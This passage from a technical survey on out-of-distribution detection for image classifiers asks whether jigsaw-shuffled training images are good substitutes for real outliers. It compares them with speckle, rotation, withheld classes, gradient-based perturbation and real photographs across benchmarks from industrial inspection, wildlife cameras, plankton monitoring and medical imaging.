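Zhang and colleagues want outliers that lie far from the training data in feature space, because these give the network a clear signal, and they report that combining the two kinds of shuffling works better for this reason. This is almost the opposite of the original argument, in which Sinha and colleagues wanted negatives just outside the data. Jigsaws are also usually justified as hard to detect. Training on shuffled images has improved detection under both descriptions, so an improvement after training is poor evidence that jigsaws are hard to detect.

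### The same aim without tiles

Other recent methods still make outliers from training images, but without cutting them up. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to the computing time that fake images add to training, and instead use the backgrounds of ordinary training images. Ruixuan Wang is an author of both this paper and TagFog.

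A trained convolutional network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. Ye and colleagues pass each vector $z_j$ separately through the classifier's last layer. If the probability of the correct class falls below a limit $\delta$, they count the region as background, and further training then shortens its vector:

$$L_{LF} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \max\left(\lVert z_j \rVert_2 - \mu,\, 0\right)$$

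Here $S$ is the set of background vectors, and $\mu$ is the length below which the penalty stops. The limit $\delta$ is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the probability of each class under random guessing. In a photograph of a bird on a branch, the leaves should fall below the limit and the bird's head should not. After training, a picture of leaves alone should produce a short feature vector and a low-confidence prediction.

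The background method keeps half of the reasoning behind jigsaws, that outliers often share their background with familiar images, but needs no artificial images with seams. It did better than TagFog on CIFAR-100 and worse on CIFAR-10, so dropping the jigsaws neither clearly helped nor hurt.

*GEODE* (2026) moves the shuffling itself inside the network. It takes the feature vectors of a batch of training images and permutes each feature separately across the batch:

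$$h^{ood}_{j,k} = h_{\pi_k(j),\,k}$$

Artificial outlier $j$ gets its $k$-th feature from image $\pi_k(j)$, where $\pi_k$ is a random permutation drawn for that feature. If a dog has high values for fur and low values for wheels, and a lorry the reverse, an artificial outlier may have high values for both. Each feature keeps its usual range of values, but the shuffling breaks up the combinations that define the classes. A jigsaw shuffle does much the same to a picture by keeping its parts and scrambling their arrangement.

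Block size in this method is the equivalent of tile size in image shuffling. Moving neighbouring features together in blocks of eight, which gives 64 blocks in a ResNet-18 with 512 features, produced slightly harder outliers and better detection than moving each feature separately. Keeping some local structure intact was useful, as it is with picture tiles. *BootOOD* (2025) also trains on synthetic outlier features and is designed for outliers whose content is close to the known classes. It outperformed earlier post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and was competitive with methods that train on real outliers.

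Regmi (2026), in *Image based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, also works on images but damages them more selectively than shuffling does. The method measures how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's answer, then uses those values to disturb the features that define the object while preserving its surroundings. A 3 by 3 shuffle also moves the surroundings, and it can leave a small object whole inside one tile. Regmi's method should avoid both problems if the classifier relies on the object. But if the classifier recognises a tench by the angler's fingers, as BagNet often did, the method will disturb the fingers and leave the fish intact.

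## How shuffled images compare with other substitute outliers

Training on shuffled images can make a classifier better at rejecting unfamiliar ones, but blurred, speckled or rotated copies might work just as well. The fairest test changes only the substitute images and uses the same detector throughout. In three such tests, shuffled images ranked second twice and near the bottom once.

### Shuffling against speckle, inversion and blur

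In *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested four ways of damaging training images to create outliers. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. They also distilled the outliers and trained the network to be unsure about them, as in outlier exposure. They call the method pseudo-outlier exposure because the outliers start as damaged training images.

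Their jigsaws consist of six to eight shuffled patches. "Invert" reverses some of the colour channels, and "mosaic" blurs the picture until nobody can recognise it. "Speckle" adds to each pixel value $x$ a random fraction $r$ of itself:

$$x' = x + r\,x$$

With $r = 0.5$, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.6, and any value above 1 becomes 1. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on ten distilled images per CIFAR-10 class, averaged over five outlier sets.

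| Outliers used in training | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | – |
| Mosaic | 64.7 | 0.7 |
| Invert | 66.5 | 2.4 |
| Jigsaw | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Speckle | 70.7 | 6.6 |
| All four kinds of damage | 72.5 | 8.4 |
| 300,000 real web images | 71.3 | 7.2 |

In a separate run with a slightly lower baseline, random noise raised the score by about 3.4 points, SVHN's street numbers by 3.0 and the web images by 6.8. Jigsaws therefore beat noise and a narrow set of real pictures, but not a broad set.

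Speckle did slightly better than jigsaws, which the theory behind both methods does not easily explain. Ma and colleagues say that the damage must noticeably change what the picture shows, because otherwise the network learns to be unsure about its own classes. But speckle moves nothing, so a speckled dog still looks like a dog. Mosaic makes the object unrecognisable, yet it gained almost nothing. Destroying the object was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain here.

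These networks were only about 52% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the ranking may not hold for better ones. Ma and colleagues also trained on the full datasets, but only with all four kinds of damage together. The damaged images gave an AUROC of 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.2% and 77.8% for the web images.

### Turning the picture instead of cutting it

Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees adds no seams and keeps the object whole, unlike shuffling its tiles. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) compared rotation with tile shuffling and four other alterations. Its method builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two mildly altered copies of one photograph and different features to different photographs. The method treats strongly altered copies as different photographs (negatives), so the network learns different features for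 a photograph and its rotated version. The network also learns to identify which alteration was applied, and the detector combines its scores for several altered versions of each test image.

In each test, one CIFAR-10 class was familiar and the other nine were outliers. All the images came from the same collection, so this is close to a pure semantic shift. The original network, trained without strong alterations, had an average AUROC of 87.9%. The table shows the results of treating each alteration as harmless or as a negative during training. The second column gives the original network's AUROC for distinguishing altered images from intact ones.

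| Alteration | Altered against intact | Treated as harmless | Treated as a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge filter (Sobel) | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Shuffled tiles | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |

Shuffling tiles improved the detection of new classes by 2.8 points, more than any other alteration except rotation, which improved it by 6.4. Part of rotation's gain came from learning to identify the alteration, and with the contrastive part alone, rotation reached 91.6%.

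Tack and colleagues recommend choosing the alteration that the original network detects most easily, as long as the picture still means something. They want outliers that are near the training data but not too near. But researchers who use jigsaws usually recommend them because they are hard to detect. In this test, shuffled tiles were the second easiest of the six to detect and the second most useful.

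Shuffling did much worse, as measured by AUROC, in an experiment by Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling*. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 without labels. The transformer sorts images into 4,096 categories that it learns during training, and an extra loss trains it to spread its probability evenly over those categories for negative images. Most of the negatives came from ImageNet, reduced to the size of CIFAR images so that the transformer couldn't identify them by their sharpness.

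| Negatives | Average of eight outlier sets | CIFAR-100 as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet, rotated | 94.3 | 92.5 |
| ImageNet, 4 shuffled tiles | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet, 16 shuffled tiles | 89.6 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet, shuffled pixels | 88.9 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rotated | 92.0 | 94.0 |

Rafiee and colleagues found that intact ImageNet photographs helped as negatives, but the same photographs in four shuffled tiles made the detector worse than it was with no negatives. This shows that shuffling can remove most of what makes an outlier useful, at least for a network trained without class labels. It doesn't refute jigsaw training, because the shuffled pictures came from ImageNet and not from the training images.

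Rotated images also have limits as substitute outliers. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset, adding rotated training images to the rotated ImageNet pictures lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 67.6%. Rotation, like jigsaw shuffling, also does little to a close-up of fabric or gravel. Tack and colleagues found that rotated negatives made a detector for such textures worse, while noisy negatives made it better.

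### Real photographs as the standard to beat

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the usual form of outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They downloaded large collections of real images, removed those that overlapped with the training or test data, and trained the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on the rest. They set the weight of the extra loss on these images using validation outliers that were separate from the test outliers.

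Artificial outliers helped less than real images. Adding noise to images didn't help, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise's statistical pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. A GAN that generated images near the boundaries between classes helped a little, raising AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Training the same networks further on real web images raised AUROC to 97.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on CIFAR-100.

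Noise failed as a substitute outlier, which seems to conflict with speckle's success five years later. The networks in the speckle experiment started much lower, so they had more to gain from any extra training signal. Speckle also scales with brightness, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe Gaussian noise. Nobody has tested which difference matters. Jigsaws carry the same risk as noise, because a network can memorise the seams as it can any simple pattern.

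Altered images may fall short of real ones in variety. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary measure that depends on how common outliers are, was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Jigsaws contain only pieces of the training classes, so those for a digit classifier show only pieces of the ten digits. Ma and colleagues found that real images worked better for digit classifiers. With SVHN as the familiar data, AUROC was 96.8% with web images and 95.5% with altered ones, which they attribute to the narrow content of the altered digits.

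### Withholding real classes

A developer who has no outside images still has real photographs of objects that a network has never seen, if that network is one trained without them. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, turn this into a procedure for choosing a detector's settings:

1. Remove $M$ randomly chosen classes from the training set and train a copy of the network on the rest.
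2. Treat the removed classes as outliers for that copy.
3. Repeat with other random choices, which gives $N$ copies.
4. Search for the settings $\phi$ that work best on average over all the copies.
5. Use those settings with the original network, which knows every class.

The search minimises

$$\bar{L}_M(\phi) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,j} L(\phi, f_i, A_{ij}, B_{ij})$$

Here $L$ is the loss when a detector with settings $\phi$ runs on copy $f_i$ of the network to separate $A_{ij}$, a sample of that copy's known classes, from $B_{ij}$, a sample of its removed classes. The experiments measure success by AUROC, so a lower $L$ means a higher AUROC. Averaging over $S$ samples per copy makes the result depend less on the random choice of classes and pictures.

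Suppose the training set contains dogs, cats, horses and lorries. For a copy of the model trained without horses, the horse images are a new class, taken with the same cameras and in the same style as the other images. Jigsaws are meant to imitate this semantic shift, but they also break up objects and add seams.

Mondal and colleagues compared their method with tuning on Gaussian noise and on adversarial versions of the training images. The gains were clearest for detectors with several settings. VRA has three settings, which determine how it suppresses, amplifies and caps activations. PLF has seven, which define a more general curve for reshaping activations. The table gives AUROC averaged over six outlier sets for the CIFAR networks and five for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

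| Detector | Familiar data | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | CIFAR-10 | 74.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| VRA | CIFAR-100 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| VRA | ImageNet | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF | CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 89.3 |
| PLF | CIFAR-100 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| PLF | ImageNet | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

Withheld classes came first in every row, though often by only one or two points over adversarial images. Noise was a poor substitute on CIFAR. The choice of substitute mattered less for detectors with a single setting. KNN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 hardly changed across substitutes, and adversarial images were the best choice for ASH on four of the five ImageNet outlier sets. Jigsaws are used to choose one block out of about a dozen, which is also a single setting, so many other substitutes might work as well.

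According to the paper's table, withheld classes gave PLF its best result on three of the five outlier sets for the ImageNet ResNet-50, not on all five as stated in the text. On textures, noise tuning reached 95.4% and withheld classes only 90.3%, an important exception that the averages don't show.

Withheld classes show the same weakness on far-OOD images when compared with a set of real outliers recommended for tuning. For PLF on ImageNet, withheld classes gave a higher AUROC on near-OOD images (78.1% against 76.8%) but a lower one on far-OOD images (91.9% against 95.3%). VRA also lost about 3 points on far-OOD images. The argument for jigsaws depends on the assumption that a detector chosen on hard cases will handle easy ones. Withheld classes are better examples of hard semantic outliers than any jigsaw, yet tuning on them still led to worse settings for the easier outliers.

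The main drawback is the amount of computation. The procedure needed 50 copies of the network for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues used fairly small convolutional networks, and each experiment took about half an hour on a workstation, but they expect the method to be computationally demanding for image segmentation and large language models. Jigsaws require no retraining when they are used only to choose settings, but Mondal and colleagues didn't include them in the comparison, so it is unknown how much accuracy a developer would lose by using them instead.

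### Damaging only the object

Regmi's method deals with two kinds of outlier that the usual benchmarks mostly leave out. The first kind is misclassified because the classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a coincidence in its training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the water. It will then classify a picture of an empty lake as a waterbird with high confidence. The second kind is the fine-grained outlier, such as a car model that looks almost like one the classifier was trained on.

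To make a substitute, the method calculates how much each pixel affects the logit $v_c$ of the correct class and adds a multiple of that effect to the picture:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,G, \qquad G = \frac{\partial v_c}{\partial x}$$

For a picture of two pixels with a logit of $2x_1 + x_2$, $G$ is (2, 1). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the pixels change by 1 and 0.5, so the pixel that matters more changes more, and the logit rises by 2.5. In a real picture, a large enough $\alpha$ ruins the bird and leaves most of the water unchanged, while the classifier's confidence in the waterbird label increases. The classifier is then trained to give low-confidence predictions on such pictures.

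The table compares FPR95 for this method with the maximum softmax probability, VOS and outlier exposure with real images. The test outliers are spurious ones for Waterbirds and the face dataset CelebA. For the aircraft and car datasets, they are aircraft and car models not seen in training.

| Familiar data | Maximum softmax | VOS | Real outliers | Regmi's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.4 | 57.7 | 33.3 | 11.4 |
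| CelebA | 56.0 | 54.7 | 100.0 | 42.6 |
| Aircraft | 63.8 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 47.9 |
| Cars | 58.2 | 63.2 | 60.3 | 40.8 |

The outliers account for only part of the improvement. The method also rescales each feature vector to a fixed mean and spread, which limits overconfidence. Without this rescaling, FPR95 on cars rose to 54.9%, only 3.3 points lower than with the maximum softmax probability.

Regmi also tested a method similar to the jigsaw, which shuffles the pixels that matter most to the classifier and leaves the background in place. With everything else unchanged, FPR95 on cars was 63.8%, much worse than the 40.8% for adding the gradient and worse than ordinary training. On aircraft the two methods had nearly equal FPR95, at 48.0% and 47.9%, but adding the gradient had the higher AUROC, 89.8% against 83.9%. Shuffling pixels worked well on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 was 29.9% against 57.5%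 for the maximum softmax probability. A scrambled car is perhaps too obviously wrong to teach a network the difference between two similar car models. Tiles keep more detail than single pixels, so a jigsaw might do better, but there are no published results for jigsaws on these four datasets.

### What each substitute keeps

Two other alternatives to jigsaw training, VOS and CnC, were mentioned earlier. VOS generates feature vectors rather than images. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's feature vectors and draws artificial outliers from the outer region, where real training images are rare. CnC ("compounded corruptions") blends training images and then damages them heavily.

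| Substitute | Local texture | Object structure | Image quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | kept inside tiles | broken up | new seams | very low |
| Rotation | kept, but turned | kept, but turned | unchanged | very low |
| Speckle | grainy | kept | reduced | very low |
| Strong blur | lost | mostly lost | reduced | very low |
| CnC | mixed and damaged | mixed and damaged | heavily reduced | several times that of jigsaw training |
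| VOS | no picture | no picture | no picture | sampling features during training |
| Added gradient | kept in the background | disturbed | object damaged | an extra gradient for each image |
| Withheld classes | real, from another class | real and whole | unchanged | training dozens of networks |
| Unrelated photographs | real | real and whole | may differ from the training data | collecting and filtering |

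Only the outliers in the last two rows show whole objects of a new kind in their natural arrangement. Rotation is a useful control for jigsaws because it changes the layout of the picture without cutting it.

### Must the substitute resemble the real outlier?

Substitute outliers don't have to closely resemble the unknown inputs they stand in for. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier to be unsure about photographs of natural scenes, and it became better at rejecting emojis and street-view letters. Training on a broad range of other images can apparently help a network learn what its own classes look like.

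But the improvement often appears on test outliers that resemble the substitutes. Ma and colleagues damaged images in four ways, including adding speckle, which is a kind of noise. On Gaussian noise, the damaged images gave an AUROC of 95.3%, compared with 85.4% for real web images. On Places365 the two were almost equal, at 68.6% and 68.8%. Including two noise sets in the average increases the damaged images' lead from 1.2 to 3.7 points, so much of their apparent advantage depends on which outliers are in the benchmark.

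Rafiee and colleagues' negatives follow a similar pattern. Rotated CIFAR-10 pictures worked best for detecting CIFAR-100, the outlier set closest to the training data. Rotated ImageNet pictures worked better for LSUN scenes, with an AUROC of 98.1% against 94.9%, and slightly better for textures. They suggest that a network trained to reject near copies of its own data stops using the simple features that the copies and the data share, although those features would have let it detect textures.

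Hendrycks and colleagues saw this trade-off when they gave difficult outliers more weight in training. The classifier got better at detecting the hardest cases and slightly worse at detecting noise. They concluded that training on hard examples doesn't necessarily prepare a detector fully for other kinds of outlier. A mixture may be safer than any single substitute, which fits the finding that all four kinds of damage together worked better than any one alone.

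Shuffled images can also resemble a test set by accident. Tack and colleagues found that the widely used resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artefacts from faulty resizing, which make the images easy to detect from simple statistics. On a corrected version of LSUN, their own detector's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3%, and that of an older detector based on predicting rotations fell from 89.2% to 77.7%. Jigsaw training had one of its largest leads over CnC on resized LSUN. If that experiment used the faulty files, a network trained to detect seams might have rejected the images because of their artefacts rather than their content.

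A developer without real outliers can't directly measure how closely substitutes resemble them. Rafiee and colleagues propose a partial workaround that needs only familiar images. They check how strongly the trained detector separates its training images from new images of the same classes, on the theory that a detector sensitive to such small differences will also detect larger ones. Among their CIFAR-10 networks, the more sensitive ones tended to be better at detecting both CIFAR-100 images and textures. However, the same sensitivity makes new photographs of known classes look less familiar to the detector, which should accept them.

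## Evidence from data that resembles deployment

A developer who sets up a detector with jigsaw images, as Yu and colleagues do, relies on those images to predict the detector's performance in use. A direct test would run the same detectors on jigsaws and on outliers from a hospital, a forest or a factory. None of the studies below includes jigsaws, so their evidence is indirect. They cover shifts that occur outside the standard benchmarks, and some also measure how well results on one kind of outlier predict results on another.

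Deployment usually mixes several kinds of change from the training data. Suppose a classifier for wildlife cameras is trained on the animals of one valley. It may then receive a species it wasn't trained on, a known species at a site with different vegetation, a picture blurred by rain, or a new species at a new site in the rain. A jigsaw made from a training image keeps that image's site, camera and weather, so it can at most represent new content. The seams between its pieces also change the picture's appearance, but no camera produces such seams.

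### Artificial defects and real ones

Industrial inspection comes closest to a direct test. Factories have many pictures of sound products and few of defective ones, so researchers create artificial defects by altering the pictures of sound products. One method, CutPaste, cuts out part of a picture and pastes it elsewhere, much like moving a jigsaw tile. According to a review, *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), the value of artificial defects depends on whether the boundary they teach also works for real defects, not on whether they look plausible.

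Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, tested artificial defects on reusable factory containers. They turned random noise into irregular patches, filled the patches with texture and blended them into pictures of undamaged containers. A simple classifier trained on these artificial defects had an AUROC of 70% on real defects. With 5% of the available real defects it reached 81%, and with 10% it reached 88%. On the textures in MVTec AD, a standard benchmark, artificial defects worked as well as 10% of the real ones (99.5% against 99.4%). A developer who had tested the method only on those textures would have greatly overestimated its performance on the containers.

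To look for the cause, they compared how real and artificial defects change a network's features:

$$\theta = \arccos \frac{d_{syn} \cdot d_{real}}{\lVert d_{syn}\rVert\,\lVert d_{real}\rVert}$$

Here $d_{real}$ is the average feature vector of real defects minus that of sound products, and $d_{syn}$ is the average change caused by adding an artificial defect. The angle between them is 0° if both kinds of defect change the features in the same direction and 90° if the changes are unrelated. It was 42° for the benchmark's textures, 65° for its objects and 73° for the containers, and detection got worse as the angle increased. Three groups are too few to establish that the angle explains this, but a developer with even a few real outliers could calculate it for jigsaws before relying on them.

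How the artificial defects were used also mattered. Three anomaly detectors that use noise-made defects only as a training signal reached 87% to 90% on the same containers, while the simple classifier reached 65% with the same kind of noise. Changing the type of noise made no reliable difference. Wahyudi and colleagues suggest that, for these three detectors, artificial defects only need to differ from defect-free products. By analogy, an unrealistic jigsaw may be good enough for some uses but not others. Teaching a classifier an explicit "unknown" class is probably one of the more demanding uses.

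Resemblance did matter in *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset of industrial images. Models trained on artificial defects did better where the real defects had similar small, point-like features. For another type of image, the artificial defects didn't cover flaws spread over a larger area. Adding nine real examples of these flaws, a number many developers could collect, raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect predictions) by 0.21, to 0.91.

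A similar problem arises with medical images. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues against using background regions as pseudo-OOD images, because healthy tissue looks very different from a lesion, whereas the lesions of an unknown disease often look like those of a known one. The method uses regions at the edge of lesions instead. Jigsaw shuffling doesn't produce images of an unknown disease either, because it leaves a small lesion whole and cuts a large one into pieces that show the same disease.

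### Five kinds of unexpected image

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, objected that most detectors had been tested only on new classes. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet as the familiar data and has twelve outlier datasets covering five kinds of shift:

- new classes
- adversarial images
- images made by a generator
- corrupted photographs, at the highest severity
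- photographs that show at least two known classes, such as a dog beside a cat, for which no single label is right

The table gives AUROC for a vision transformer. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which the training features vary most.

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
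| Maximum softmax | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 |
| Combination of eight scores | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 |

ViM detects images of new classes very well but does little better than guessing on adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector has the opposite strengths. It also scores most photographs containing two known classes as more familiar than ordinary photographs.

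Which shift is hardest to detect also depends on the network. For the maximum softmax probability on the transformer, corrupted photographs are harder to detect than new classes. On a ResNet-50 the order is reversed, with an AUROC of 67.3% for new classes and 86.7% for corrupted photographs. Part of the reversal may come from ImageNet-O, one of the three sets of new classes, because its images were chosen to be difficult for classifiers.

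Jigsaw-shuffled images could plausibly stand in for some generated images, such as an animal with its legs in the wrong place, and perhaps for some new classes. They are poor substitutes for adversarial images, which have an intact layout, corrupted images, which have damaged fine detail, and photographs of two whole objects. A detector chosen using jigsaws would therefore be untested on at least three of these five kinds of image.

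The method in the last row combines eight detectors, so there is no need to choose one. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores that the detectors gave to correctly classified ImageNet images, then flagged any image with an unusual combination of scores. The method needs no real or artificial outliers. It averaged 84.4% over the five shifts, compared with 77.6% for the best single detector, but it is slower because it runs all eight.

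### Wildlife cameras and satellites

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine CLIP-based methods on progressively more realistic data in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. ImageNet-X splits the ImageNet classes into a familiar half and an outlier half, separating closely related classes. For example, the dalmatian is familiar and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is an outlier. ImageNet-FS-X adds artistic renditions, corrupted photographs and a newer collection of photographs to both halves. Wilds-FS-X uses wildlife-camera pictures that include new species and camera sites, and satellite images that include new types of building or land use and later years.

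Performance on ImageNet-X did not reliably predict performance on the wildlife pictures. NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of unknown things from 16 images per known class, came first on ImageNet-X with an AUROC of 81.0% but last on wildlife with 57.6%. NegLabel, which adds labels for things outside the known classes and needs no such training, came eighth on ImageNet-X with 72.2% but first on wildlife with 78.7%. On the satellite images, all nine methods scored between 51% and 57%, close to guessing.

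Classifying known animals more accurately didn't guarantee better outlier detection. Without extra training, CLIP named 7.6% of the known animals correctly at familiar sites. The LoCoOp method raised this to 45.4%, but its AUROC for detecting outliers was 65.5%, below the 76.4% of a simple method without extra training.

Jigsaws seem badly suited to wildlife camera images, because the animal may be small enough to stay whole inside one tile. The benchmark also counts pictures with no animal as outliers, and shuffling a picture doesn't remove the animal. The effect of shuffling varies more across satellite images, since it would break up a runway but hardly change a wheat field. A jigsaw made from either kind of image would not show what a new site or a later year looks like.

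### New plankton from the same bay

The plankton benchmark in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a pure change of content. The training images and the near and far outliers all come from one collection made in Daya Bay, near Shenzhen, where a bloom of some species can clog the cooling system of a nuclear power station. The classifier learned 54 classes. The near outliers are 26 other biological classes, mostly rarer or less important for monitoring, and the far outliers are 12 classes such as bubbles, particles and body fragments. A third group of outliers comes from seven unrelated datasets, such as street numbers and indoor scenes.

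Han and colleagues compared 22 detectors on nine types of network. These are the AUROC figures for four of them.

| Detector | New plankton classes | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 |
| Maximum softmax | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 |

Half of the detectors, 11 of 22, did better on the new plankton than on unrelated images, so a detector that does well on hard cases may not do as well on easy ones. The maximum softmax probability, for example, was worse at rejecting street numbers and kitchens than unfamiliar plankton. The comparison slightly favours the new plankton, because each detector's result comes from whichever network suited it best, chosen separately for near and far outliers. That choice also makes all the figures optimistic, since a developer without outliers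 couldn't make it.

Valuable plankton are rare in the raw images, so a monitoring station might want to keep 99% of them instead of the usual 95%. Doing so raises the share of new plankton that ViM wrongly accepts from 23% to 64%, and the share of bubbles and particles from 14% to 46%.

Of the outliers, jigsaws most resemble body fragments, since both show real tissue without the animal's normal layout. Jigsaws look much less like bubbles, and they don't have the body plan of another species. The benchmark also has no images from another camera or bay, although Han and colleagues list both as problems for real monitoring.

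### Other scanners, operations and diseases

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) groups 14 medical datasets into three benchmarks and tests 24 post-hoc methods. One classifier detects dividing cells in tissue slides, another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. Each benchmark includes images of known classes whose appearance has changed, for instance because of a different scanner or surgical smoke. The near outliers include other cancers, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The far outliers come from other parts of medicine, such as eye surgery and heart scans.

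These are the AUROC figures for near outliers.

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, weighted layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Maximum softmax | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

The leading method's result needs two qualifications. The method learned its layer weights partly from real outliers, which jigsaws are supposed to replace, and it seems to detect mainly changes in appearance. It almost perfectly separated a set of tissue images whose species, cell type, scanner and institution all differed from the training data, but did much worse on a set from the original scanner and institution, where only the cell type was new. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the method's use of early layers.

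A jigsaw-shuffled image keeps the scanner's colours and the tissue's stain, so testing on it could show that a detector relies on them too heavily. This is an advantage over substitutes that look different throughout. However, a shuffled brain scan could be far easier to flag than a scan of a stroke, because shuffling scatters the anatomy, while a stroke damages one region and leaves the rest of the brain in place.

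Confidence-based scores failed for a different reason. The surgical classifier gave an average probability of 79% when it recognised a grasper in familiar videos, but 94% when it labelled something a grasper in videos of robotic kidney surgery on pigs. Its features for the unfamiliar instruments were close to the grasper class, so these scores rated the instruments as very familiar. The maximum softmax probability also did worse on the far outliers of the surgery benchmark (32.5%) than on the near ones (50.2%), another exception to the rule that methods that work on hard cases also work on easy ones.

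The ranking of methods on ImageNet did not hold for medical images. Methods that use features tended to do better on medical images, while methods that use logits or probabilities did better on natural photographs. Most published results for jigsaw-shuffled images come from natural photographs, so they are weak grounds for using these images in a hospital.

### Should a detector flag a new scanner?

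The benchmarks also differ on what counts as a correct answer. Full-spectrum detection, proposed by Yang and colleagues, requires a detector to flag new classes but accept known classes in a new style. For example, it should accept an X-ray from another hospital if the X-ray shows a condition the classifier was trained to recognize.

Requiring detectors to accept familiar content in other styles changes the results drastically. With a classifier of handwritten digits, the energy score separated digits from similar-looking images of letters with an AUROC of 99.7%. When the familiar side also included house numbers and digits from another handwriting collection, AUROC fell to 25.5%, meaning that the detector usually rated the letters as more familiar than the digits. A score based only on low-level style had reached 99.8% on the original test, so that test could be solved without using the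 images' content.

Their remedy, called SEM, subtracts the style from the score:

$$SEM(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Here $p(x)$ measures how common the network's final features are in the training data, and $p(x_n)$ measures how common the style is, using simple statistics of the first layer. Suppose two pictures both have $\log p(x) = -9$. The first shows a known object in an odd style, with $\log p(x_n) = -7$, so its SEM score is −2. The second shows a new object in a familiar style, with $\log p(x_n) = -1$, so its score is −8 and the detector flags it.

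One test used chest X-rays from one region of Spain as training data and treated X-rays from two other sources as acceptable inputs. SEM separated the X-rays from CT scans with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 11.3% for the maximum softmax probability. But SEM scored only 52.5% against the small everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, because ignoring style can mean missing the clearest sign that an image doesn't belong.

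Gutbrod and colleagues take nearly the opposite position for medicine. Privacy rules and small datasets can make it hard to train a model that works on images from a new scanner, and then a warning may be more useful than a model that tolerates the change. When scoring detectors, they therefore count images of known classes with a changed appearance as inputs to flag.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept the images its classifier labels correctly and flag the rest, which is also the basis of Wang and colleagues' measure. Images of new classes always count as errors because no available label is right, but a sketch of a cat may be acceptable for one classifier and not for another. An ordinary ResNet-50 labeled 36.2% of artistic renditions correctly, and the largest CLIP model they tested labeled 87.7% correctly. Rejecting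 every rendition would therefore discard many correct answers from CLIP, while accepting them all would let through many errors from the ResNet.

This view also affects the threshold. Developers usually set it to accept 95% of all familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the correctly classified ones. Because these tend to score higher, the threshold can be stricter, and every method they tested then accepted fewer images from new classes. They also found that maximum softmax probability was generally best at identifying the classifier's mistakes.

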